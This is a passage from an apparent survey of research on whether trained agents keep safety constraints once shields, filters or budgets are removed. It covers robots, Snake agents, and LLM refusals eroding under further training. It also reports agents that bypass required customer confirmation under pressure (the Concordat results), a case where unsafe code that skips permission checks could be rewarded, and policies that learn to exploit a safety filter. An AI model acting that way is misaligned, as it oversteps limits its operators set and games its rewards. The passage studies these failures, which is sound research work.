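With a limit on average cost, the gamble is better. Its average cost is 0.5, exactly the limit, and the agent earns 0.8 every time because nothing stops it after a high-cost outcome. With a hard stop, half of the gambles exceed the budget and end the episode before the reward arrives, so the gamble earns an average of only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, less than the 0.5 from the safe option. An algorithm that learns under the average limit will choose the gamble, and it will earn less than it could if someone deploys it with a hard stop.

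With a hard budget, the right action can also depend on how much of the budget is left. Suppose an agent with the same budget of 0.5 begins with a step that uses either 0 or 0.5, with equal probability. It then chooses between an action that uses no budget and earns 0.5 and an action that uses 0.5 and earns 1. If it always takes the lower-reward action, it earns 0.5. If it always takes the higher-reward action, it earns 1 half of the time and nothing otherwise, so it also averages 0.5. But if it takes the higher-reward action only when enough budget remains, it averages 0.75. Chen and colleagues therefore define a policy as a rule that takes both the state and the remaining budget into account.

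Sauté gives its policy this information, but that doesn't guarantee the policy will use the budget well. In *CRAX*'s Point Goal task, the result depended heavily on the discount factor Sauté applied to the budget. With a factor of 0.95, the robot practically ignored the limit and had a cost of about 100. With 0.999, its cost was 0.2 and its reward was slightly below zero.

Two algorithms in the OmniSafe results end each training episode when the cost budget runs out. On navigation tasks, 10 of their 16 average costs are exactly 25.00 with no variation, as we would expect if the budget ran out in every episode. On speed tasks, 8 of their 12 average costs are below 4. A robot can obey a speed limit by slowing down, which it controls directly, but to avoid hazards it has to see them and steer around them. The difference in costs may therefore reflect the robots' skill more than the reward they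 could gain by breaking the constraint.

The hard stop did not make these policies overly cautious. On CarButton1 they earned rewards of 4.5 and 4.3, more than any other constrained algorithm, even though the stop cut their episodes short. But we can't infer from a cost of 25.00 how the policy would behave without the stop. The robot might have kept hitting hazards at the same rate until the time limit.

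### Soft limits on a lunar robot

A gentler version of the hard stop makes the loss of future reward depend on how bad the violation is. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues used this method in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. The robot must walk over rough ground in lunar gravity and bring its gripper to a given position and angle. The constraints cover collisions, stability and power use, among other things.

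At each step, the training program works out a termination probability

δ = max over i of pᵢ × min(violationᵢ / largest violation of i so far, 1)

and multiplies the reward for that step and all later steps by 1 − δ. The designer sets pᵢ, the highest termination probability that constraint i can cause. For a hard constraint pᵢ is 1, and Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues treat any violation as the end of all further reward. For a soft constraint pᵢ is lower, and small violations cost little.

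Suppose that p is 0.25, that the robot receives a reward of 1 per step, and that each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1 percent. The robot's rewards are then worth 100 in total. A violation a fifth as large as the worst one so far gives δ = 0.05, and it raises this total only if it adds more than about 5.3 to that step's reward. A violation a hundredth as large as the worst one gives δ = 0.0025, and it does so if it adds more than 0.25. Even a well-trained policy will therefore break soft limits slightly wherever doing so adds enough reward. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues accept this and describe soft constraints as strong preferences, not guarantees.

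Their results are consistent with that. The trained policy spent as little as a tenth as much time violating soft constraints as an unconstrained robot did, and it never violated a hard one. On average, the gripper ended 3.2 centimeters and 6.8 degrees from its target.

Because the formula takes the maximum, only the worst violation counts at any step. A robot well over its power limit gets no extra penalty for also leaning too far, as long as the lean is the less severe violation.

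Enforcement can even encourage violations, because designers often subtract small penalties from the reward, for instance for jerky movement, and the total can become negative. If a step's total reward is −2 and a violation gives δ = 0.5, the training program records −1, a better score. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this by rewriting every penalty as a reward that can't fall below zero, such as a bonus for smooth movement.

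### Forgetting and incentive

A robot that keeps learning can also forget a safety rule, even one it gains nothing by breaking. Suppose a running robot with a speed limit damages a joint, learns to limp, and then has the joint repaired. Learning to limp changed some of the network weights that produced its old gait, so the repaired robot may now run badly and sometimes too fast, even though the speed limit applied the whole time.

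Cost alone can't distinguish forgetting from incentive, because it can rise in both cases. The reward on the original task is more informative. Forgetting usually lowers it, since the robot has lost skill as well as restraint, whereas a robot that speeds because speeding pays will earn more. An experimenter can also vary the two causes separately:

| Do the robot's conditions change? | Is the limit enforced? | Likely cause if cost rises on the original task |
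|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | forgetting |
| no | no | incentive |
| yes | no | either or both |

The remedies differ as well. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard method against forgetting, penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. It is less effective when the robot has an incentive to break the rule. The runner with three policies, for example, meets its cost limit of 25 by using the medium policy in a share p = 0.625 of its episodes. Once enforcement stops, raising p gains 12 units of reward per unit of p. If training adds a penalty of (k/2)(p − 0.625)², the runner stops at p = 0.625 + 12/k, where the marginal penalty equals the marginal reward. With k = 120, p rises to 0.725 and the cost to 29. Keeping the cost below 26 would require a k of more than 480. If speeding earned no extra reward, even a weak penalty would keep p at 0.625.

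The criterion for which weights are important also matters. If it is based only on reward, the method will protect the robot's ability to run fast, but may leave the weights that slow the robot down free to change.

*CRAX* includes two experiments that change the conditions during training. In one, the policy learns the three difficulty levels in order, with the limit always in force. This helped on some tasks, but the results cover only the hardest level, so they don't show whether the policy forgot the easier ones. In the other, the policy trains without any limit for half of the steps and under the limit for the rest. On a task where an arm must reach targets among hazards, three of the four algorithms ended above the limit, apparently because the policy had trouble unlearning unsafe behavior. On a walking task, policies trained this way ended up using more of their budget and earning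 more reward than policies trained under the limit throughout. The order of training can therefore affect the final policy, even when the final limit is the same.

Zhang and colleagues froze their trained policies and ran them with ten new random seeds. No multiplier was active, so this was effectively a removal test for speed limits. It is harder to say what happens when training on reward continues. None of the OmniSafe, FOCOPS, *CRAX* or SteinGate experiments removes a speed limit and a hazard rule in the same way and then keeps training. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained separate policies with and without a given constraint, which measures what the constraint contributes during training but not how long a policy would keep to it afterward.

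A side-by-side test would also have to match how much reward the agent gains by breaking each rule. HalfCheetah can more than double its reward by breaking its speed limit, while the Point robot in *CRAX* gained two goals out of 33 by driving through hazards. If the rewards weren't matched and the agent broke the speed limit sooner, the larger reward could be the reason, rather than the form of the rule.

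## Prohibitions after enforcement ends

Several research groups have trained agents under a prohibition, stopped enforcing it and recorded what the agents did next. Some agents stayed out of the forbidden region, while others entered it more often than agents trained without any protection. Breaking the rule earned little or no reward in most of these experiments, so the difference seems to come mainly from whether the agent had learned what happens after a violation.

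### Snakes trained behind a shield

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake moves through a maze of corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own color before its opponent finishes, or by cutting the opponent off so that it crashes. The safety rule forbade a snake to run into the other snake or its own body.

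A shield enforced the rule. While the snake traveled along a corridor, a program looked about 15 steps ahead and calculated the lowest collision risk the snake could still achieve after taking each exit from the next crossing. As on the lava grid, the shield blocked every exit whose risk was above a threshold, but if no exit was below the threshold, it left the safest one open.

The researchers trained four copies of one agent for 270,000 steps each. One had no shield. Another had a strict shield with a threshold of 1 percent, which blocked exits without giving the agent any signal. The other two had what Könighofer and colleagues call an informed shield, which also gave the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked exit. One informed shield was strict, and the other blocked only exits with a risk above 50 percent. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the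 strict one.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with the strict shield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Silent shield, 1% | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Informed shield, 1% | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Informed shield, 50% | 741 | 925 | 184 |

No agent lost a game by colliding under the strict shield, so the last column roughly measures how many games each agent lost because it couldn't avoid collisions on its own. The number is almost five times as high for the agent that trained behind the silent shield as for the agent that trained without one.

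None of the agents had a reason to collide, since they gained 10 points for an apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. The reckless agent had a reason to take risks, because cutting off the other snake meant getting close to it. But Könighofer and colleagues also trained a more cautious agent, which earned nothing for cutting off its opponent, and again the copy trained without a shield had the fewest collisions once the shields were off. The copy trained with the strict informed shield came closer to that number with the cautious agent than with the reckless one.

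### What a block conceals

The snakes learned through deep Q-learning. A neural network estimated the future reward of each possible move, and the snake usually picked the move with the highest estimate. After each move, training adjusted that move's estimate to better match what followed.

Suppose at some crossing a left turn is worth 40, and a right turn leads to a crash worth −100. An unshielded snake turns right a few times, crashes, and its estimate for the right turn falls. A shielded snake can't turn right, so its estimate comes only from other crossings and is never corrected. If right turns have gone well elsewhere, the estimate might be 60. The error is harmless while the shield is on, because the snake has to turn left anyway, but once the shield is turned off, the snake turns right and crashes.

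An informed shield, which attaches a penalty of −100 to the blocked turn, only partly fixed this. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty came too early. It fell on moves that might lead to a collision some steps later rather than on the move that caused the crash, which made it harder for the agent to learn what the penalty was for. Another likely reason is that the shield limited which positions the snake saw, so the snake had no practice in escaping dangerous ones. Its first mistake without the shield would then put it in an unfamiliar position.

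With the strict shield back on, all four agents won between 906 and 925 games, so training behind a shield did no harm as long as there was a shield afterward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports this with a proof that a policy can train behind a filter and still reach the best performance the safety rule allows, provided that the same filter stays on at deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* relies on the filter even more. If a short search finds no safe action close to the policy's proposed action, a separately trained fallback policy takes over, so the task policy never has to learn how to escape such situations.

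### Penalizing the proposed action

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, set out to train robots that would not need the filter. CBF stands for control barrier function, a tool engineers use to keep a machine within a set of safe states. For a robot among obstacles, the function can be the clearance, the distance between the robot's edge and the nearest obstacle. Clearance may shrink by no more than α times its current value per second, so the robot has to slow down as it gets closer.

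Each training step goes as follows:

1. The policy proposes a velocity.
2. The training program checks whether this velocity would reduce the clearance too fast.
3. If so, the filter replaces it with the closest velocity that obeys the rule, and the simulator carries out the replacement.
4. The program subtracts a penalty for the original proposal. One part of the penalty is the amount by which the proposal broke the rule. The other grows with the size of the correction, up to a maximum of 1.
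5. The policy updates on the sum of the task reward and this penalty.

Suppose that α is 2 and the robot is half a meter from an obstacle, so it may approach at no more than 1 meter per second. If the policy proposes 1.5 meters per second straight at the obstacle, the filter cuts this to 1.0. The penalty is 0.5 for exceeding the limit plus 0.63 for the filter's correction, for a total of 1.13. (The second part is 1 − exp(−0.5²/σ²), where 0.5 is the size of the correction, and Yang and colleagues set σ to 0.5.) In their navigation task they multiplied the total by 100, so the penalty for this one proposal would be 113 points, while the reward for moving toward the goal was at most 20 points per step.

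The policy therefore receives a bad score for a dangerous proposal, even though nothing dangerous happened. Unlike the penalty in the Snake experiment, this one gets smaller as the violation gets smaller, so the score indicates which way to adjust the policy.

The removal test used a flat square world in which the start, the goal and the obstacles changed position every time. Yang and colleagues report how often the robot reached its goal in 1,000 random layouts, and the table shows how often it failed. The researchers describe a failure as a collision with an obstacle or a wall, but a robot that ran out of time would also miss its goal, so the true collision rates may be a little lower than the failure rates.

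| Training | Failures with the filter on | Failures with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 1.0% | 7.3% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 8.1% |
| Filter only | 1.2% | 61.3% |
| Neither | not tested | 48.6% |

The penalty accounts for almost all of the safe behavior that remained. With 1,000 layouts, a difference between 7.3 and 8.1 percent could easily be chance. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training and sped up learning. It may also have made the policy more robust to disturbances. When the robot was randomly pushed, the policy trained with both the penalty and the filter failed in 8.3 percent of layouts once the filter was removed, compared with 12.4 percent for the policy trained with the penalty alone.

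The policy trained with only the filter did worse than the policy trained with no safeguards, probably because it learned the wrong behavior from the filter. PPO, the training algorithm, makes a proposed action more likely if a good result follows it, but when the filter replaces that action, the result comes from the replacement. A policy that steers at an obstacle slides safely past it and keeps collecting reward for progress, so it learns to steer at obstacles. Simply failing to learn to avoid obstacles wouldn't fully explain the result, since that wouldn't necessarily make the policy worse than one trained without the filter.

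In this task, too, the robot had little to gain from a violation. A collision lost it a point, and the reward for progress appears to stop once the robot crashes.

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in simulation and ran them on a real one without the filter. On an obstacle course, the robot located obstacles with a camera and steered away from them even when its velocity command pointed at one. This is a somewhat harder test because walking policies normally earn reward for following the command, so obeying the safety rule meant giving up some reward. On stairs, the rule concerned the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The robot couldn't see the stairs and relied on its joint readings. It climbed up and down steps 30 centimeters high, but when it ran a policy trained without the filter and penalty, it caught its feet on the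 risers and stumbled.

These runs are demonstrations, and Yang and colleagues give no violation rate for the humanoid. The simulated task is better evidence. In that task, the trained policy failed about seven times as often without the filter as with it. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) gives the general reason many engineers still want a filter at run time. Safety training makes violations rarer in the situations a robot usually meets, but doesn't ensure that the policy obeys the constraint in every state.

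### Recording a shortcut as a failure

A penalty only makes sense for a learner that has a reward. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent without one. The agent estimates each action's chance of leading to a given goal and takes the action with the highest estimate. It learns from every trip twice. It first treats the places it reached as if they had been its goals, so the estimates for the actions that led there get a target of 1. It then considers the goal it was trying to reach, and the target is a learned measure of how close to that goal it ended up.

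The agent moves up, down, left or right in steps of 0.05 on a square map that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. A circular danger zone of radius 0.4, with a core of radius 0.2, lies in the middle. Nothing physically stops the agent from crossing the zone, but starts and goals always lie outside it.

To teach the ban, Zhang and colleagues set the target to 0 for any action that would take the agent into the zone, whatever happened afterward, which they call clamping. Suppose the agent goes straight through the middle of the zone and reaches its goal. The step into the zone would normally get a target near 1 because it led to the goal, but clamping makes the target 0, both for the original goal and for every place along the way that the agent treats as a goal. The agent therefore learns that entering the zone won't get it to any of them.

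The agents trained with clamping alone, with one of two kinds of blocking, or with clamping and one kind of blocking. Under "re-select", the training program replaced an unsafe choice with the best safe one. Under "stay", it left the agent where it was. Clamping and blocking were both off at test time, and each setting was tested on 5,000 trips across five training runs.

Almost all versions of the agent reached their goals accurately and kept out of the core, routing around the zone even though nothing stopped them from entering it. Zhang and colleagues plot the rates of entry into the core but don't give the numbers. The measure is also lenient because the core covers only a quarter of the zone, so an agent could regularly cut through the outer ring without raising its rate.

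The ban made some trips longer, but on most trips the agent had nothing to gain by crossing the zone. The direct route from (−0.8, 0) to (0.8, 0) takes 32 steps, and going around adds 16, which still fits within the 50 steps of an episode. But because the agent can't move diagonally, many routes have the same length. It can go from one corner of the map to the opposite corner along the edges without taking extra steps. A detour adds steps only if the start and the goal face each other across the zone, which is the case for roughly one random pair in ten.

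At least one version without clamping must also have succeeded, which seems to conflict with the Snake results. The training method may explain this. At every step, it pushes the estimate for the action taken toward 1 and, with a weight of 0.2, pushes the estimates for all available actions toward 0. If the agent takes an action in a share f of its visits to a position, the two pushes balance at an estimate of f/(f + 0.2), which is 0.83 for an action it always takes, 0.71 for one it takes half the time and 0 for one it never takes. The estimate for a blocked action therefore drifts toward 0, as if the action had failed, without anyone penalizing it. In Q-learning, an action the agent never tries keeps its existing estimate.

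The same reasoning may explain why "stay" worked less well for some of the other algorithms in the comparison. If the agent's record contains an attempt to enter the zone, followed by a successful trip from the same spot, a method that imitates past trips will also imitate the attempt.

### Sudden and gradual removal

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tried to phase out the shield while the agent was still learning. They used six small grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one, it must cross a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it is. In another, a rover must reach the opposite corner without running out of fuel.

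The agent trained for 5,000 episodes, the first 1,000 behind a full shield. The researchers then either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of the 5,000 episodes that had a violation, averaged over the six tasks.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
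| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

When its shield was removed suddenly, an agent still violated the rule in 10 percent of episodes after learning, compared with 0.1 percent when the shield was removed gradually. With sudden removal, all of the agent's violations during learning must have come in the 4,000 episodes after the shield was removed, so it broke the rule in almost half of those episodes.

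When the shield is on 95 percent of the time, one unsafe choice in twenty goes through and has its real consequence, which in the maze is a loss of 1,000 points. The agent can then learn from occasional penalties that a full shield would prevent, while the rest of its behavior is still intact. The violation count during learning was low partly because the shield still blocked many unsafe choices as it faded, so the five violations afterward are better evidence of what the agent learned.

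Here even sudden removal left the agent safer than one that had never had a shield, the reverse of the Snake result. Two differences probably matter. The Snake agents stopped learning before the test, while these agents, after losing the shield, kept learning from a reward that punished violations. These tasks were also very hard to learn without a shield. In the maze, an agent choosing at random crashed after about 12 steps, so it rarely found the goal. With the shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps.

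### Information and incentive

| Experiment | Forbidden | What the learner received for an unsafe choice | Did violations pay? | Without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Könighofer and colleagues, silent shield | collisions | nothing | no | 698 wins in 1,000, against 870 for unshielded training |
| Könighofer and colleagues, informed shields | collisions | −100 for each blocked exit | no | 741 and 776 wins |
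| Yang and colleagues, filter only | hitting obstacles or walls | credit for the filter's correction | no | 61.3% failures |
| Yang and colleagues, filter and penalty | hitting obstacles or walls | a graded penalty on the proposal | no | 7.3% failures |
| Zhang and colleagues, clamping | a circular zone | a record of failure | on about a tenth of trips | mostly kept out of the core |
| Carr and colleagues, sudden | traps, collisions, empty tank | nothing, then the real loss | generally not | 10% of episodes |
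| Carr and colleagues, gradual | the same | the real loss, at first rarely | generally not | 0.1% of episodes |

Könighofer, Yang and Zhang and their colleagues ran removal tests. Carr and colleagues ran continued-training tests, but these were easy because the reward discouraged violations, so further training tended to repair the policy rather than erode it.

Together, these results are good evidence about the role of information. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty on the proposal and kept the task and the filter the same, the failure rate without the filter fell from 61 to 7 percent. The results are much weaker evidence about the role of incentive, because almost none of the agents had a strong reason to break the rule. The Snake results do show that a policy may break a rule because it hasn't learned to avoid violations, even when the rule is slack and the reward punishes them.

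If the danger-zone agent kept learning without the clamp, its estimates for entering the zone would rise again, at least where crossing is quicker. The zeros in its record came only from the clamp, and nothing else in the method would preserve them. The agent's random movements would sometimes carry it into the zone on the way to a goal, and those trips would now count as successes. The rise would probably be slow at first, since the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate and would rarely enter on purpose.

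### Refusals after further training

Training a language model to refuse harmful requests also imposes a prohibition, in this case on what the model may write. Developers usually train refusals first and then often train the model further on other tasks, such as mathematics, with a reward that does not depend on safety. This further training is in effect a continued-training test of the refusals.

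Cho and colleagues analyzed the case in which a program can check the answer, so that a response earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. As an earlier section described, the best policy under a penalty for departing from the reference model multiplies the probability of each response by w = exp(g/β), where g is the chance that the response succeeds and β is the weight of the penalty. Let s be the chance that the response is safe. For any given prompt, the average safety of the model's responses then changes by

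Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where both quantities are averages over the reference model's responses. The proof takes two lines. The new average safety is E[s × w]/E[w], because each response now counts w times as much. By the definition of covariance, E[s × w] equals E[s] × E[w] + Cov(s, w), so dividing by E[w] and subtracting the old average, E[s], leaves the formula. Cho and colleagues present it as an upper bound on the size of the change, but the proof shows that it is exact.

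In a made-up example, someone asks a model for a script that tidies up a server, and a test program checks whether the script works. Some of the model's scripts are unsafe because they delete files without asking. In both columns below, 90 percent of the reference model's scripts are safe and half of them pass the test.

| Script | Safety and success unrelated | Unsafe scripts pass more often |
|---|---|---|
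| safe, passes | 45% | 42% |
| safe, fails | 45% | 48% |
| unsafe, passes | 5% | 8% |
| unsafe, fails | 5% | 2% |
| Safe after training, β = 0.5 | 90% | 85.4% |
| Safe after training, β = 0.001 | 90% | 84% |

At β = 0.5, a script that passes has a weight of e² = 7.39 and one that fails has a weight of 1, so the average weight is 4.19. In the last column the covariance is −0.19, and dividing it by the average weight gives a drop of 4.6 percentage points. Where safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero, so there is no change, however strong the training.

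Lowering β to 0.001 makes little further difference, because at that point the model writes almost only scripts that pass, and 42 out of every 50 of those are safe, so the drop can't go further. A penalty this weak therefore gives no real protection at the optimum. Cho and colleagues have a second, worst-case bound based only on how far the model has moved from the reference, but it is very loose. For the last column at β = 0.5, it allows a change of up to 76 percentage points, while the actual change is 4.6.

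The theorem's prediction depends on whether safety and success are unrelated. Cho and colleagues assume that they are, and argue that a well-designed reward makes it so, for example by being zero outside the target task. On the prompts that matter most, the assumption holds trivially. An ordinary math problem has almost no unsafe answers, so s barely varies, and a request for a weapon recipe has no correct answer for a program to check, so g is always zero. In both cases the covariance is zero or nearly zero, and the theorem predicts little or no change.

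Real models do change on such prompts because the same weights produce every answer, so an update that improves algebra can accidentally alter a refusal. The theorem omits this effect because it finds the best response distribution for each prompt separately. The effect can be large, as shown by the rise in harmful answers from the two models after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to reasoning problems.

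### What the safety benchmarks found

Cho and colleagues compared eight models from the Qwen2.5 family with the versions they started from. Six had been trained with reinforcement learning, five on math and one on code, and the other two with supervised fine-tuning. The models were tested on 1,418 prompts from five benchmarks: 178 that ask for hate speech, 40 on divisive topics such as immigration, 100 on physical danger, 100 harmful questions and 1,000 varied adversarial requests from the BeaverTails collection. One classifier gave each response a harm score from 0 to 4, and another, HarmBench, judged whether it was harmful.

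On average, reinforcement learning lowered the share of harmful responses by 3.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.8. Cho and colleagues conclude that training on checkable rewards leaves safety intact. The results for individual models are less reassuring. The rates below pool all 1,418 prompts and use HarmBench's judgments.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
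|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on math, REINFORCE++ | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on math, GRPO | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL on math | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on math | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on math | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | fine-tuning, OpenThinker | 9.8% | 25.0% |
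| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | fine-tuning, s1.1 | 9.8% | 44.1% |

All of the average improvement comes from the two runs that started with the math model, which already answered most harmful requests and so had few refusals to lose. In the other four runs, the harmful share rose by between 0.6 and 4 percentage points. Three of these runs started from instruction-tuned models, labeled "Instruct", and are the best test of whether refusals last. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rise was concentrated in the 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, where the harmful share went from 9.9 to 15.7 percent, an increase too large to be chance.

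But these losses are small compared with those from supervised fine-tuning, and a model that refused most harmful requests before training on math still refused most of them afterward. This training gave no reward for harmful answers, so the result fits the odds formula, under which an action with no advantage doesn't become more common. The small increases in harmful answers look more like side effects of shared weights than effects of the reward.

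The comparison with fine-tuning isn't quite fair, because the fine-tuned models had changed much more in every respect. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 13.3 percent at the start, 16.7 percent after reinforcement learning, and 60.0 and 53.3 percent after the two kinds of fine-tuning. On MATH500, a set of easier competition problems, reinforcement learning raised its score only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent. A model that has barely changed at math probably wouldn't change much at refusing either. The run on Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence for Cho and colleagues' conclusion, because that model's MATH500 score rose from 64.6 to 78.2 percent while its harmful share rose by only 2.6 points.

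Two features of the training kept the models close to where they started. One was the penalty for departing from the reference model, whose weight β was 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models that Cho and colleagues trained themselves and 0.001 for the larger one. Weights this small would barely restrain a model at the optimum, as in the script example. The other was early stopping, which ends training before the model gets near that optimum, so it probably limited the change more than the penalty did. Cho and colleagues varied the algorithm, the model size, the task and the way they sampled and prompted responses, but they didn't vary the penalty or the stopping point, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

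They also didn't measure the covariance, although a developer could do so before training by sampling responses to the training prompts and grading each one for success and safety. The covariance would almost certainly be zero for arithmetic. It could well be negative for an agent that writes and runs code, because skipping a permission check may be the quickest way to pass the tests. If so, further training would reward the violation, and the results on math prompts give little indication of how long a refusal would last.

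## Capability restrictions on AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through tools, for example by running commands, searching the web or editing files. Operators usually limit what the agent can use or do. These capability restrictions may cap the agent's tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), tool calls or spending. They may also block access to the network or certain files, or forbid any action that a person hasn't approved. Here too, we can't tell from a restriction's form whether breaking it would increase the agent's reward, even though the caps look like the runner's speed limit and the forbidden actions look like hazard circles.

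### Whether the task needs what is restricted

As with robots, a restriction is binding if it lowers the best result the agent could get, and slack if it doesn't.

Suppose an agent has a coding task and a research task. The coding task is to fix a rounding error in a billing program whose source code and tests are on the same machine. It takes 60 short tool calls and 30,000 tokens. The research task is to report on every trial of a new drug published this year. It takes 35 tool calls but 300,000 tokens, because many calls return a whole paper.

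| Restriction | Restricts | Coding task | Research task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | an amount | slack | binding: the papers don't fit |
| 40 tool calls | an amount | binding: too few test runs | slack |
| $10 of spending | an amount | slack: nothing to buy | binding: one paper costs $30 |
| No network access | a region | slack | binding: the papers are online |
| No changes to existing files | a region | binding: the fix is such a change | slack |
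| Approval before any email | a region | slack | binding if a missing result requires writing to its authors and the approver is away |

Role-based permissions try to keep restrictions slack by matching them to each agent's job. *Mozi* (2026), a system of agents for drug discovery, gives the example of a literature-search agent that shouldn't be able to start expensive simulations or overwrite experimental data. Searching the literature requires neither, so the ban doesn't make that agent worse at its job, but it would prevent an agent that runs simulations from doing its job.

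Required approval is harder to classify because it depends on another person. It is slack if the approval will come in time and binding if it will be refused. *Concordat* (2026) tested customer-service agents that had to get the customer's confirmation before making a change. Under pressure, a standard agent broke this rule in 29 of 128 runs with the Claude Haiku model and in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1. In 13 of the Haiku runs, the standard agent passed the task and an agent under *Concordat*'s controls did not. In 11 of those 13, the controlled agent handed the customer to a human after repeated refusals, while the standard agent made the change without confirmation. The benchmark gave the standard agent full marks in those 11 runs, so a developer who trained on those marks would reward the violation.

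### Training under token and search limits

Token limits measurably reduce performance. In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025), Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla trained small language models to solve math problems in very few tokens. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and within the token limit, and 0 otherwise. The limit applied to every answer rather than to the average.

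A model that writes 140 tokens per answer almost never meets the final limit of five tokens, so that limit would give it hardly any reward to learn from. The researchers therefore started with a loose limit and tightened it separately for each problem. At each step, the training program sets the limit as close to the final one as it can while still letting at least half of the model's recent attempts earn the reward. Suppose four attempts at a problem were all correct and took 20, 40, 60 and 80 tokens. The program sets the limit at 40, which rewards the two shorter attempts. The model's next attempts are likely to be shorter, and the limit drops again.

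They also proved how much gradual tightening can help in a simple case, a tree in which the agent turns left or right H times and only the leftmost path is within the limit. An agent that chooses at random needs an average of 2^H attempts to find that path once. With gradual tightening, the number of attempts grows only as H³. For a tree of depth 12, the theorem's formula gives about 2,750 attempts with a 5 percent allowed chance of failure, compared with 4,096 for random choice. For a tree of depth 20, it gives about 12,400, compared with more than a million.

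The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens | Correct and within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 138 | 0% |
| No limit | 91% | 121 | 0% |
| Final limit from the start | 61% | 5 | 61% |
| Limit tightened gradually | 74% | 3 | 74% |

The second and third rows differ by 30 points of accuracy. Gradual tightening reached 74 percent with even fewer tokens, so poor training accounts for at least 13 of those points. The limit itself accounts for at most 17, and perhaps less if a still better method exists.

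The accuracy column counts correct answers of any length, so the model didn't have to be brief to score well on it. The two accuracy figures agree, so the model had in effect passed a removal test. It would be less likely to pass a continued-training test, because longer answers could earn it up to 17 more points if training rewarded only accuracy.

Search limits are harder to set because the value of a search changes as the model learns. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first trained a question-answering agent with a reward for correct answers alone. By step 50 it searched on nearly every question, and eventually about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence. When they then subtracted a fixed penalty for search calls, searches fell sharply, accuracy was lower than without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250.

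A reasonable penalty on searching can keep an agent from learning to search well. Suppose each search carries a penalty of 0.1 and a correct answer gets a reward of 1. If an agent writes poor queries, searching might raise its chance of a correct answer only from 20 to 25 percent. The expected gain of 0.05 is less than the penalty, so the agent learns not to search. With practice, its searches might have raised the chance to 60 percent, a gain well above the penalty, but it gets no practice once it stops searching.

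Tang and colleagues' remedy has two stages. The agent first trains without any penalty until its accuracy stops improving. After that, the program has the agent attempt each question several times with search and several times without:

1. If at least two attempts without search succeed, every search on that question costs reward.
2. If only attempts with search succeed, the program penalizes only searches beyond the smallest number that any correct attempt needed.
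3. In unclear cases there is no penalty.

The penalty also applies only to fully correct answers, so the agent can't gain by giving a quick wrong one.

On seven sets of questions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 45.8 percent accuracy with 1.13 searches per question. The most accurate competing method reached 43.6 percent with 1.89 searches. Applying the penalty from the start cut accuracy to 40.9 percent. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method was slightly less accurate than the same competitor, at 48.7 against 49.8 percent, but used 0.97 searches instead of 2.19. Limiting searches to that level therefore meant a small loss of about one point of accuracy for about 1.2 fewer searches per question.

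An operator who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. *CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to rewrite another's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task. The program tests the new prompts, keeps the best and rewrites those. Each limit has its own Lagrange multiplier, which the program updates from the costs of the best prompts. It uses the multipliers to rank the candidate prompts and to tell the rewriting model which limits need most attention.

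The agents handled airline, retail and telecom customers under limits on tool use, requests for human help and prompt length. The prompt optimizer CAPO met every limit in all six combinations of three domains and two models, while each of the three other optimizers did so in at most one. When the researchers tightened the tool-use limit too far, the search no longer found a prompt that complied, so the limit's multiplier rose to the maximum and stayed there.

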